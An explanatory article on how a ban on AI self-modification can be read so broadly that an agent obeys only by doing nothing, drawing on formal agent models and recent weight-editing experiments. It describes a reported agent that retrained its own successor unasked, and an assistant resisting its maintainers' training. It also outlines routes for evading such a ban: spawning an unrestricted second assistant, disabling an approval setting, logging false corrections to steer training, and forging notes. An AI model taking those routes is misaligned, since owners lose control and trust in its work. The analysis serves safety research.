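# How a broad ban on self-modification can forbid an AI system to learn or act

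## What a ban on self-modification asks for, and how doing nothing can satisfy it

In artificial intelligence, self-modification is a change that an agent makes to itself. An agent here is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or an assistant that answers email. The textbook case of self-modification is a program that rewrites its own source code, but the term has no settled boundary, and people have also applied it to learning a fact and making a promise. This vagueness matters because "never modify yourself" is one of the simplest safety rules for a powerful AI system. This reference calls the rule the *literal ban* when it is applied to everything its words cover, regardless of its purpose. An agent may be able to obey the literal ban only if it stops learning and acting.

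Such a rule is appealing because engineers find it hard to reason about a system that rewrites itself. The program they tested may not be the one that later runs. A botched rewrite could break the agent. A subtler bug could corrupt its goals, so that it competently pursues the wrong thing, and an agent that already had bad goals could delete its safeguards. Fixed code limits the damage because, for example, an agent that concluded it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi could not do so.

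A common reply to these worries is that a capable agent will protect its goals through any rewrite, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But this applies only to changes whose effects the agent foresees correctly, and it offers no reassurance if the goals were bad to begin with. The more ordinary objection to a ban is that an agent that cannot change its own code cannot repair its own bugs, though it might report them, and its owners go without whatever improvements it would have found. A cautious owner could accept those losses, but would find it harder to accept an assistant that does no work.

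### The parts that can change

Most current AI assistants run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. A network's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During *training*, a program gives the network examples, or scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights so that better outputs become more likely. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

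The model's behaviour still varies a great deal with its *context*, the text or other input available to it when it produces its next output. With the same weights, a model will answer the same question differently after reading a different document. Context normally disappears when a session ends. *Memory* here means whatever the system stores outside its weights and can read back later, such as a file of notes.

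A *policy* describes the agent from the outside, as a function that gives its next action for every possible history. A history is the full sequence of the agent's past actions and observations. The available actions usually include a *null action*, which the designer labels "do nothing". The designer has to choose what that means. For a robot arm holding a cup of coffee, it might mean keeping still, or it might mean cutting power to the motors, which could spill the coffee.

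A designer can impose a rule on these actions in two ways. A hard constraint strikes the forbidden options off the list before the agent compares the rest. A penalty leaves them on the list and subtracts points, so that the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

R(a) − λM(a),

where R(a) is the reward for doing the task, M(a) is 1 if the action counts as self-modification and 0 if it does not, and the penalty weight λ sets how much a violation costs. Suppose that booking a meeting earns 10 points, that the null action earns 0, and that booking happens to count as self-modification. Under a penalty of 3 the agent books the meeting, for a net 7 points. Under a penalty of 20 it does nothing. Under a hard constraint it does nothing whether the meeting is worth 10 points or 10 million. The word "never", taken at face value, describes a hard constraint.

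### An hour with an office assistant

Suppose an AI assistant books meetings for an office. It runs on a language model, keeps a notes file that it reads at the start of each session, and can see the staff's calendars. A settings file controls what it may do without asking a human. Its owner adds the line "never modify yourself" to its instructions. Below are the things the assistant would do in an ordinary hour, each with the case for and against counting it as a change to itself.

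| Time | What the assistant does | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Loads its instructions and notes file into its context | The text will steer every later output | It starts this way each day, and nothing in storage has changed |
| 9:05 | Reads a message from Priya, who wants to meet the finance team on Thursday | It will now do things that it would not otherwise have done | Reading is input |
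| 9:10 | Learns that Room 4 is closed for repairs | It has a new belief and will avoid the room | It reasons in the same way as before |
| 9:15 | Books Thursday at 2 p.m. | It will see this entry later and turn down requests that clash | The calendar belongs to the office |
| 9:20 | Promises Priya an agenda by Wednesday | It has committed its own future conduct | A promise is a sentence in an email |
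| 9:30 | Writes "Priya prefers afternoons" in the notes file | The note outlasts the session and will shape later bookings | The note is about Priya |
| 9:40 | Writes and saves a short script that compares ten calendars | It has new code, which it will run again | The script is a tool, and the original program is intact |
| 9:50 | Logs a colleague's correction for the company's nightly training run | Its weights will differ tomorrow because of the log | The company does the training |
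| 9:55 | Finds the setting that makes it ask a human before inviting outsiders, and considers switching it off | It would be removing its own safeguard | Hard to think of a reason |

Only the 9:55 item resembles anything the owner was afraid of, but all the others also count as modifications under a test that sounds reasonable: an event modifies an agent if the agent afterwards behaves differently from how it would have behaved without the event. The test is appealing because it ignores mechanism. An assistant that has stopped asking before it invites outsiders has changed in the way that matters, whether the difference is in its code, its settings or its notes. But the test also counts Priya's message as a modification. Serving a request means behaving differently because of it, so an assistant that never changes by this standard has to ignore her.

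The last column gives some reasons an action might not count as self-modification, but each reason would also excuse something the owner would want to stop. If the notes file is only a record, the assistant may write in it that outsiders no longer need approval, then read that line tomorrow as an instruction. If training is the company's doing, the assistant may log false corrections that push its weights in a direction it chooses. If a script is only a tool, the assistant may save one that sends invitations without going through the settings. Whoever writes the rule has to say which notes, logs and scripts are acceptable, because "never modify yourself" does not specify this.

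### Obeying by doing nothing

Suppose the owner also installs a monitor, a program that applies the behavioural test to every proposed action and blocks any that fail. By ten o'clock the monitor's log lists no violations, but the assistant has opened no messages and booked no rooms, so Priya has no meeting.

This is *degenerate compliance*, which means satisfying a rule in a way that defeats the reason for having the system. In the cases that matter here, the system complies by taking only the null action, and a system that does this is called *inert*. The assistant has not malfunctioned, because doing nothing is the correct choice under the rule as the monitor applies it. A more capable assistant would make the same choice sooner.

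A human secretary given the same instruction would assume it concerned something technical and go on booking meetings. A language model may well do the same. The literal reading becomes a practical danger when something applies the instruction without the secretary's sense of its purpose. This could be a formula in the training objective, a monitor like the one above, or a model that has learned in training to adopt the strictest reading of any safety rule.

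Disobedience is a different failure from degenerate compliance. If the assistant switches off the 9:55 setting, it has broken the rule on any reading, and the owner can find the evidence in the settings file. Degenerate compliance produces no violations, so an owner who measures safety by counting violations will mistake it for success. The missing meetings reveal the failure only if someone also counts meetings.

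In *evasion*, the agent keeps to the letter of the rule, but the feared change happens by another route. The assistant leaves its own settings alone, sets up a second assistant without the approval step, and forwards all the invitations to it. Stephen Omohundro described this pattern in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper on what goal-seeking systems would tend to do by default. He imagined a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own machine code. Some changes would still help the system reach its goals, so it would look for ways to get the benefit without triggering the revulsion. It might build improved versions of itself, hand the new algorithms to external helpers, or add a programmable layer on top of its machine code.

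On the discussion forum LessWrong, the question *unchangeable code possible* asks whether fixed code could stop an AI from rapidly improving itself. The answers describe similar ways around the restriction. According to one answer, fixing the code is easy enough. Ordinary commercial software often runs unchanging code and stores its changing data separately, although this separation tends to be weaker in AI. But fixing the code achieves little, because an AI whose code is in read-only memory could copy that code to another machine, then edit and run the copy, or write a new AI from scratch with the same goals. On its original machine, it could build an interpreter, a program that treats stored data as instructions. This requires only some writable storage and a fixed program that reads it. The AI could also try to persuade whoever controls changes to the code.

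These are arguments about what a sufficiently capable system could do, not experimental results. They explain why a rule-writer feels pressure to widen the ban, but each extension meant to prevent evasion also forbids some of the assistant's ordinary work. A ban on creating programs would stop the assistant from building a successor, but it would also stop it from writing its calendar script. A ban on influencing the people who maintain it would rule out scheduling their meetings as well as persuading them, since they work in the office too. If the rule-writer keeps adding such extensions, the null action eventually becomes the only one the assistant is allowed to take.

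### Early attempts to draw the line

People discussing AI risk on internet forums noticed early on how broad the word "self-modification" is. In one exchange, a participant suggested that humanity should make do for a century or so with AIs that could not self-modify, and that any later AI should contain a core of code it could not alter. Another commenter asked what would count as self-modification. Making a promise could count, since the person who makes it presumably behaves differently afterward than they otherwise would have, and so could learning a fact. This is the behavioural test from the office example. The commenter therefore asked for a classification that would separate safe forms of self-modification from unsafe ones.

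One answer was to count only structural changes, leaving out beliefs, memories, the movement of the agent's own limbs and anything comparable to day-to-day metabolism. Another was to list the permitted kinds of modification. A third was to protect only the AI's rules for reward, on the grounds that an AI must be able to change some of its internal values to learn. The analogy was to drug addiction, in which people interfere with their own reward circuitry and wreck their lives. Someone then asked how anyone would enforce this, and whether they would use a negative term in the reward function. Such a penalty would be part of the reward rules it was supposed to protect.

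One commenter doubted that any clean border separates self-modification from learning, because design and operation mix easily in practice, even if they look separate on paper. The commenter asked whether an AI may rewrite a program if it leaves alone the interpreter that runs it and, if not, whether it may follow spoken instructions or invent some for itself. One reply was that read-only hardware exists, so a clean border is possible. An AI on such hardware could still simulate a modified version of itself, but it would judge the results by its original goals, just as a person can imagine a sociopath's reasoning without becoming one.

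The reply is right that hardware can keep a piece of code from changing, but this helps less with deciding what to protect that way. If the office assistant's weights are on a read-only chip, everything that happened in its hour of work can still happen, including the note that waives approval for outsiders. If its notes and context are on the chip too, the assistant cannot take in a request.

Another contributor tried to solve the problem through the system's design. The AI would have a fixed thinking algorithm, a fixed decision algorithm and a changeable database of beliefs. The decision algorithm would never receive an option that altered the code or changed beliefs "in unapproved ways". This hard constraint leaves room for learning and is much more careful than the literal ban, but someone still has to decide which changes of belief count as "unapproved". The contributor also noticed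 that the system's top-level goal makes sense only in terms of its beliefs, so the goal's meaning can shift as those beliefs change, even if its code is fixed.

One critic described something close to an inert system. In many proposed designs for general AI, the critic said, the system thinks by running procedures that its earlier thinking produced, so its makers could not turn off self-modification for safety's sake without giving it a lobotomy. In that case the designers do the damage by removing a part the system needs, whereas in degenerate compliance the system ends up in the same condition by following its instructions, with nothing removed.

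The sharpest of these exchanges was about pocket calculators. A calculator's memory changes whenever someone presses a key, but few people would say that it modifies itself. One commenter explained this with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. On this view, only a change to the table would be self-modification, not a change to the tape. Tetris, likewise, moves its blocks without changing its rules. Another participant objected that a universal Turing machine also has a fixed table, but can imitate any other machine, including one that keeps rewriting its own table. Whether an observer sees the rules change therefore depends on whether they look at the outer machine or the one it is imitating.

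## Which description of the agent the rule applies to

The argument about Turing machines depended on which machine the observer was watching. Researchers who study self-modifying agents mathematically have to answer that question in a definition, and their definitions differ. As a result, the literal ban is harmless in one model and crippling in another, even for an agent that takes exactly the same actions in both.

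### An action that includes the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give one definition in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They start from the usual picture in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In this picture, the agent takes an action at each step and the environment returns an observation, but the agent's actions cannot affect its policy.

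To make self-modification possible, they turn each action into a pair:

aₜ = (wₜ, πₜ₊₁).

Here wₜ is the *world action* at step t, such as pressing a button or sending an email, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that will choose the agent's action at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself at step t picks its current policy, πₜ, again. A policy is *non-modifying* if it picks itself after every possible history.

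In this model the agent always chooses a next policy, and keeping the old one is one of the choices. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a related model in which an action determines both what the agent does to the world and its resulting internal state. They remark that choosing not to self-modify is then conceptually no different from choosing to.

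The literal ban rules out every pair whose second half differs from the agent's current policy. Every world action, such as pressing a button or sending an email, stays available because the agent can combine it with keeping its current policy.

The agent picks the name of a policy, not the policy itself. If every policy could pick any policy directly, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, so some policies must go without names. Computer programs make natural names, with an interpreter that turns each program into the policy it computes. Two programs with different text can compute the same function, and swapping one for the other doesn't change the policy. So a rewrite that makes the office assistant faster without changing its outputs is not a policy modification, even if every line of code is new. But a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has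 modified itself in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it will follow a different policy afterwards.

### A learner with two buttons

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification under this definition. Everitt and colleagues say so explicitly of Q-learning and SARSA, two standard methods that keep a table estimating how much reward each action will lead to in each situation and revise it as rewards come in. As the table changes, so does the agent's *state-to-action map* (what it would do in each situation given what it has learned so far), but the agent follows a single policy throughout.

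A very small learner shows how both can be true. It has two buttons, A and B, and starts out valuing A at 0 and B at 0.2. It normally presses the button with the higher value, except that its programmer has scheduled a trial of the other button on the second press. After each press it moves the value of the button it pressed halfway towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value).

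The 0.5 is the *step size*. In this example, B always gives a reward of 0.2 and A always gives a reward of 1, though the learner is not given this information.

| Press | Values before | Button | Reward | Values after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0, B 0.2 | B, the higher | 0.2 | A 0, B 0.2 |
| 2 | A 0, B 0.2 | A, the scheduled trial | 1 | A 0.5, B 0.2 |
| 3 | A 0.5, B 0.2 | A, the higher | 1 | A 0.75, B 0.2 |

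After the second press, the learner's preferred button has changed from B to A. There is only one situation, so the learner's state-to-action map has one entry, and that entry has changed. If the ban applies to this map, the learner has violated the ban.

The policy, by contrast, does not change. For the first three presses, it is to press B, then A, and then, if B gave 0.2, to press A again if A gave more than 0.4 and B otherwise. The cut-off is 0.4 because half of 0.4 is 0.2, the value of B. The learner had this policy before it pressed any button, and would have gone back to B under the same policy if A had given no reward. The reward of 1 determined which line of the policy applied but did not change any of the lines, so anyone who applies the ban to the policy will say that the learner has kept it.

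The choice of description affects how much the learner collects. If the ban protects the policy, the learner goes on to collect 1 per press. If it protects the state-to-action map, the learner has to discard what it learned from its trial and return to B, where it collects 0.8 less per press for as long as it runs.

This argument applies to sophisticated learners as well as simple ones. AIXI is a theoretical agent that needs far too much computation to run on any real computer. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, intended it as a gold standard for general intelligence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI's policy as fixed, although its actions adapt to what it perceives. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game could alter the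 player. A ban on changing the policy would not limit AIXI's ability to learn or act.

### When remembering means rewriting

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also have the agent output an action together with its next policy, and Everitt and colleagues describe the two models as similar. But the policy in Everitt and colleagues' model receives the whole history as input, while in the first of Orseau and Ring's models it receives only the last observation. That agent's limited storage has to hold both its source code and its working memory, so to remember something it has to write it into the program that will run next. Orseau and Ring mention in passing that the new program might be the same as the old one or differ slightly, perhaps with the last observation written into it.

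In this model, the button learner constantly modifies itself. At the third press, its program receives a reward of 1, presses A, and replaces itself with a new program that contains 0.5 where the old one had 0. It must rewrite itself even to keep track of which press comes next. Under the ban, the program could replace itself only with an exact copy. It could still follow a reflex, such as "after a reward of 1, press A", but it could not keep a running estimate or schedule a trial for the second press, because it would have nowhere to store the estimate or the count.

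The same learner, pressing the same buttons for the same rewards, either never modifies itself or does so all the time, depending on whether the modeller treats its history as something it is given or something it has to store. A real system has to store its history somewhere, such as in a file or on a chip, so Orseau and Ring's version is more realistic, and it is also the version in which the ban does the most damage.

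Ring and Orseau had used the other arrangement a year earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. There they define an agent entirely by its code, but the code takes the history as an input, so the agent can learn without rewriting its code. One of their agents, the "survival agent", has a goal much like a ban on changing its code. It earns a utility of 1 at each step while its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. It has good reason to learn, because the better it understands its surroundings, the better it can protect its code.

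Yet Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one of two actions is safe, and the other causes the environment to delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it never tries the dangerous action again, so it will never find out if that action later becomes harmless. An agent with other things to gain might take the risk. Still, the argument shows that a rule can leave an agent's learning mechanism intact and still discourage the agent from using it.

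### From the goal outwards

Policies and maps are descriptions of an agent rather than parts of it, so a practical ban has to protect something an engineer can find in the system. The candidates, roughly from narrow to broad, are the goal, the source code, the weights, the memory, and any internal state that affects later behaviour. The list is simplest to read cumulatively, with each ban also covering everything before it.

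A ban on changing the goal forbids the least. Everitt and colleagues model such changes with a different pair, in which the agent picks a world action and its next *utility function*, the formula that scores how well things are going. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a line of text that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A goal ban forbids submitting that line, but the agent may still learn openings or improve its search for good moves. The ban also would not stop the agent from making the chess program report false wins, because that would corrupt only the utility function's input, not the function itself.

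A ban on changing goals has to apply only to top-level goals, or the office assistant could not accept a task. At 9:05, for example, it acquired the aim of finding Priya a slot on Thursday. The instructions of an assistant built on a language model state only part of its top-level goal, and the rest is somewhere in the weights. The owner could try to infer the goal from behaviour, but then the ban would cover nearly everything, because any change in policy can be read as a change of goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that for any policy in the standard model, one can write down a utility function that the policy maximises. The function assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have taken.

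A ban on changing *source code* also forbids bug fixes and speed-ups. It would rule out the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. But it hardly limits what a modern system learns, because training changes the weights and can leave the code unchanged.

If the ban covers the *weights*, training has to stop. The button learner's two values act as its weights, so they would stay at 0 and 0.2, and the learner would go back to B after its trial. But a programmer could build a second version that never overwrites its two starting values. It would log every press and reward, and before each press it would calculate the current values from the full log. Without a ban, the two versions would always press the same buttons, but a ban on changing weights would stop only the first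 from learning.

A ban on changing *memory* closes that gap, since the log is memory. It also stops the office assistant from writing down that Priya prefers afternoons. The ban covers the context only if the owner counts text that disappears at the end of a session as memory.

Someone who wants the rule to leave no gaps will end up describing the agent as *any internal state that affects later behaviour*. This is almost the behavioural test that stopped the assistant from reading its messages, but limited to what happens inside the machine. It covers the counter that determines which press the button learner makes next, and a half-finished sum, because the next step depends on it. Fallenstein and Soares's definition of an action has the same effect. If an action includes the internal state that the agent ends up in, a ban on changing that state permits only actions that leave the agent exactly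 as it was. A computer works by changing its internal state, so the assistant could not finish working out a reply to Priya.

### Where the agent ends

The word "internal" applies only if the agent has an inside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. Orseau and Ring's later models remove the separation in stages. First they let the environment overwrite the agent, so that the agent proposes its next program and the environment returns the program that will actually run. Then they let the environment do the agent's computing too. They suggest picturing the agent as a patch of cells in the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules switch cells on and off. The programmers choose the patch's starting pattern, and the grid's rules determine what happens to the agent after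 that. Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary may quickly blur or disappear, and that the agent may drift away from its original cells. They list "Who is the agent?" among the questions that the model lets people discuss, with the initial program and the utility function as possible answers.

Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that this last model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It would also be hard to base a rule on it, because a ban on changing the agent would have to specify which cells to protect, and the model does not identify them after the first step.

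In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) write that it is not formally clear, and may not even be definable, what counts as self-modification for an agent embedded in its environment. They therefore use Everitt and colleagues' model, in which the agent is separate from the world and modifies itself through special actions. The definition is clear in that model because the modeller has marked in advance which half of each action concerns the agent, but the office assistant's emails and files are not marked this way.

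Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that self-modification is always one part of a system acting on another, and that the part making the change has to stay fixed at least until the change is complete. If that is right, "never modify yourself" doesn't specify which part must not be changed or which part must not change it, and a usable rule would have to specify both.

### Five ways to change a learner

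Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, do divide the system into parts. They want to know when a system that changes its own way of learning can still be relied on to learn, and they sort such changes into five kinds:

- *Algorithmic* changes affect how the system learns, for example its update rule, its step sizes or the point at which it stops.
- *Representational* changes affect what it is able to express, for example the features it uses or the memories it can look things up in.
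- *Architectural* changes affect how information flows through it, for example the depth of a network or the way it passes work to tools.
- *Substrate* changes affect the kind of machine it runs on and how much that machine can store.
- *Metacognitive* changes affect the procedure that proposes and approves all the other changes.

Wang and colleagues' main example is a program that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. With a polynomial of degree 1, which is a straight line, the program can split the range into two classes at a single point. With degree 2, it can also separate the middle of the range from both ends. Adjusting the coefficients of the line is ordinary learning. Switching to a different method of adjusting them is an algorithmic change, and moving from degree 1 to degree 2 is a representational one. Only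 the move to a higher degree expands the set of classifications the program can make, and their main theorem limits how far that set can grow before learning is no longer guaranteed.

This breakdown does not fit anywhere on the scale from goal to internal state. It leaves out weights that a fixed procedure adjusts, but includes some additions to memory, which come later on the scale. It also leaves out the goal, because Wang and colleagues' framework treats the utility function as the test that a proposed change must pass, rather than as one of the five parts. The list therefore omits the change that the chess agent made, which is also the one people tend to fear most.

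The definitions disagree even about simple events. In each row below, the system's original program provides for the change.

| Event | Everitt and colleagues | Orseau and Ring, when the program sees only the last observation | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button learner raises the value of A to 0.5 | Not a modification | Modification | Not a modification |
| A learner switches to a different update rule | Not a modification | Modification | Modification (algorithmic) |
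| The sorting program moves from degree 1 to degree 2 | Not a modification | Modification | Modification (representational) |

Wang and colleagues note that a procedure that starts with one method of adjustment and later switches to another still defines a single map from histories to actions or updates, so it is an ordinary learning algorithm. They count the switch as self-modification anyway because they want to study how the system chooses when to switch. Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

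### A rule that forbids nothing

A ban on changing the function from histories to actions permits far too much, which is why it lets the button learner learn and the assistant work.

Suppose the assistant's original program contains an extra instruction to replace itself, after thirty days, with a program that never asks a human before inviting outsiders. On day 31 the assistant is running different code and the safeguard is gone. Its owner would call this a clear case of self-modification. Yet a single function, fixed since the first day, describes what the assistant does throughout. Under that function, the assistant asks when its history is shorter than thirty days and doesn't ask when it is longer. The ban didn't apply to the button learner because its policy had always included switching to A, and the same reasoning exempts the assistant.

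Everitt and colleagues' model does distinguish the two cases, because its histories record which policy the agent picked at each step. The assistant picked a new one on day 30, and the learner never did. If the histories contain only world actions and observations, the distinction disappears. Everitt and colleagues prove this in an appendix, as a step towards showing that optimal policies exist. They take any self-modifying agent and a history of world actions and observations that it could produce. Because the agent's choices are deterministic, only one sequence of policies can have led to that history, so the history determines which policy is in charge at the end and what that policy does next. Together, these next actions define one fixed function from histories to world actions. This function makes every history exactly as likely as the self-modifying agent did, and it has the same expected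 utility, provided that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function refers to the modifications themselves.

The proof also explains why the ban restricted agents so little in the paper's model. Anything an agent can do by changing its policy can also be done by another agent with a fixed policy. This equivalence ignores computing time and storage, and a real agent might need to rewrite itself to run the better policy at all.

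In the most extreme case, a thought experiment in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can collect an enormous reward, but only by altering itself so that it can never again do anything except a default action. If its original program leads it to accept, the function that describes the agent gives the default action after every history in which it has accepted. That function does not change when the agent accepts, so on this reading the agent has not been modified, even though it has destroyed its own ability to act.

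Protecting the function also does not protect its inputs. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study agents whose code is fixed but whose record of the past can be altered by the environment. If someone changes the button learner's log after the second press so that A appears to have given a reward of 0, the learner will press B next, even though its function is unchanged. Orseau and Ring prove that a record must be false if it contains an action that the agent's policy would not have taken. This test would expose a log that began with A, but not one with the right buttons and the wrong rewards. If the log is a file that the agent can edit, the agent can forge it too.

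An owner who wants to prevent the rewrite on day 30 has to forbid changes to something smaller than the whole function, such as the program or the approval setting, which brings back all the difficulties of choosing a part. The function itself can change only if something alters the agent without leaving a trace in its history. An engineer might swap the assistant's disk overnight, or a stray particle might flip a bit in its storage, and afterwards the same history would lead to a different action. Anything the assistant does to itself follows from its function and its history, so a ban on changing the function applies only to changes that the assistant did not make.

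## How the rule forbids training updates and learning from a prompt

A ban on changing the weights at least looks easy to check, because an engineer can compare the stored numbers from one day to the next. Training changes them in small steps, each of which follows the formula

new weights = old weights − η × gradient.

The programmer chooses a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the system did on an example. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so subtracting it from the weights moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size is η.

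The button learner has already taken such a step. Suppose its loss is half the squared difference between the reward and the value it had given the button. When it first pressed A, the value was 0 and the reward was 1, so the loss was 0.5. The gradient is the value minus the reward, or −1. With a step size of 0.5, the new value is 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, as before, and the same press would now give a loss of 0.125. Training a language model updates billions of weights at once in this way, often with a loss that is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that came next.

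The formula does not specify what does the subtraction. The button learner's own program does the subtraction, so it seems natural to say that the learner changes itself. A language model usually only produces outputs, while a separate program calculates the gradient and overwrites the weights.

### Who makes the change

In the simplest arrangement, developers collect text, run a training program and release the new weights. The developers modified the model, so the update is not self-modification.

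The company behind Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, retrains its coding model on live use and can produce a new version every five hours. An automatic pipeline collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor reported that users of the retrained model kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

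The model's own behaviour helps determine the update. Cursor says its method for training the model that suggests code as people type works only on samples from the version it is currently improving. After each update, the company therefore has to release the new version and see how it behaves before it can make the next one. The company wrote the pipeline that calculates the updates, and users' reactions supply the scores, but the model would have ended up with different weights if it had made different suggestions.

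The rule "never modify yourself" forbids only changes the agent makes to itself, while "never be modified" forbids any change to it, whoever is responsible. When the office assistant logs a colleague's correction at 9:50, it can still follow the first rule, provided that the nightly training run counts as the company's act. It cannot follow the second while the company continues to train it. To try, it would have to discard the correction or otherwise obstruct the people who maintain it. The owner who asked for a stable assistant would then have one that resists repair, which is arguably worse than one that does nothing.

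The narrower wording still allows the assistant to log false corrections. Forbidding any change that the assistant foresees and helps to cause would address this, but it could also forbid ordinary work, such as properly booking a meeting. If the assistant knows about the nightly run, it can foresee that anything it does may end up in the training data. Staying silent may not help, because a training process can also score a failure to answer.

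A model can also write the new weights itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace that blocked gradients and training tools. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to test an edit, before submitting or withdrawing the edit. One fault of the original model was that it sometimes ran on until it reached the length limit, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

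The smaller models in the same family show why an owner might want a ban. The smallest made no edit, the next withdrew edits that had failed its tests, and the third submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. According to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model behind its own future instances without being told to.

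Even in Fan and colleagues' experiment, it is not obvious what "yourself" refers to. The running model keeps its old weights throughout the session. The edit affects only the test runs it requests and any copies that load the new weights later. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a related experiment at MIT, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Neither model modified itself, so a rule against self-modification would not have applied to either, even though the edit greatly changed the small model.

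Another approach is to judge a change by whether people still understand the system afterwards, regardless of who made the change. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI) describes a class of designs that use algorithms people understand and avoid extensive self-modification. In the discussion below the page, a commenter defending the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, grants that one can define a network undergoing gradient descent as "improving itself", but says this does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on.

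That distinction would permit the nightly training run and forbid the assistant from replacing the training program with one of its own design. The distinction is useful, but people understand gradient descent much better than they understand the weights it produces. A model could pick up a bad goal even if its update rule fits on one line. Another commenter asked how to classify an agent that keeps finding better features to learn from and training itself on them. The commenter thought this was not self-modification in the classic sense but might still lead to a very capable system.

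### A prompt as a change of weights

A model can learn something new from its prompt, without any training update. If the prompt contains a few invoices, each labelled with the right category, the model will often categorise the next one correctly. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that it has the same effect on the output as a particular change to the weights.

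Most language models are *transformers*, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an *attention* layer, which combines the current token with information from the context and outputs a list of numbers. A small neural network then processes this list, first multiplying it by a grid of weights, W. In the simplest version of a block, the context can affect this network only through the list.

Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a token x on its own, and let A(C, x) be its output for the same token with the context C. The difference between them, δA = A(C, x) − A(x), is what the context contributes. Dherin and colleagues ask how W would have to change for the block to give the same output without the context. Provided that A(x) is not all zeros, the smallest change that makes the network's first step come out the same is

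ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). Multiplying a column by a row gives a *rank-one* matrix, a grid whose rows are all multiples of one another. The formula works because multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W δA, the part lost when the context was removed.

For a small case, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves any input as it is. Suppose the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. Then δA is (0, 2), W δA is also (0, 2), and ‖A(x)‖² is 1. The column (0, 2) times the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with a single 2 at the lower left:

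```
W = | 1  0 |    ΔW = | 0  0 |    W + ΔW = | 1  0 |
    | 0  1 |         | 2  0 |             | 2  1 |
```

With the context and the original weights, the network's first step leaves the input (1, 2) unchanged. Without the context but with the changed weights, the input is (1, 0). The top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the result is again (1, 2). The rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it produces the same output.

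The change works only for this token. Suppose that for a second token the attention output is (0, 1) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The changed weights above leave (0, 1) unchanged, so they don't reproduce the context's effect. The second token needs a matrix with a 2 at the upper right instead. In general, no single fixed change to the weights exactly reproduces the effect of a context, so replacing the context requires calculating a new change for each token.

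Real transformer blocks are more complicated, partly because some of the attention output bypasses the small network. Dherin and colleagues handle this with a second change, to a list of numbers that the block adds at the end. When they tested the result on a ten-layer transformer, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the original single-block result to every position in the text, to later blocks in the stack, and to a more accurate model of real blocks. Its proof covers one step of text generation at a time.

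*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight changes that have the same effect as a prompt, for the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models. To test them, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, recalculated the weights before every token, and got the same forecast, word for word. At the lower numerical precision that companies often use, the two versions agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable form of the calculation brought this back to 100%.

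### What the equivalence proves

Dherin and colleagues stress that the computation with changed weights is "never performed on the hardware". In normal use, the stored weights are identical before and after the Mars forecast. A prompt therefore does not break a ban on changing stored weights, but any prompt that affects the output breaks a ban on anything equivalent to such a change.

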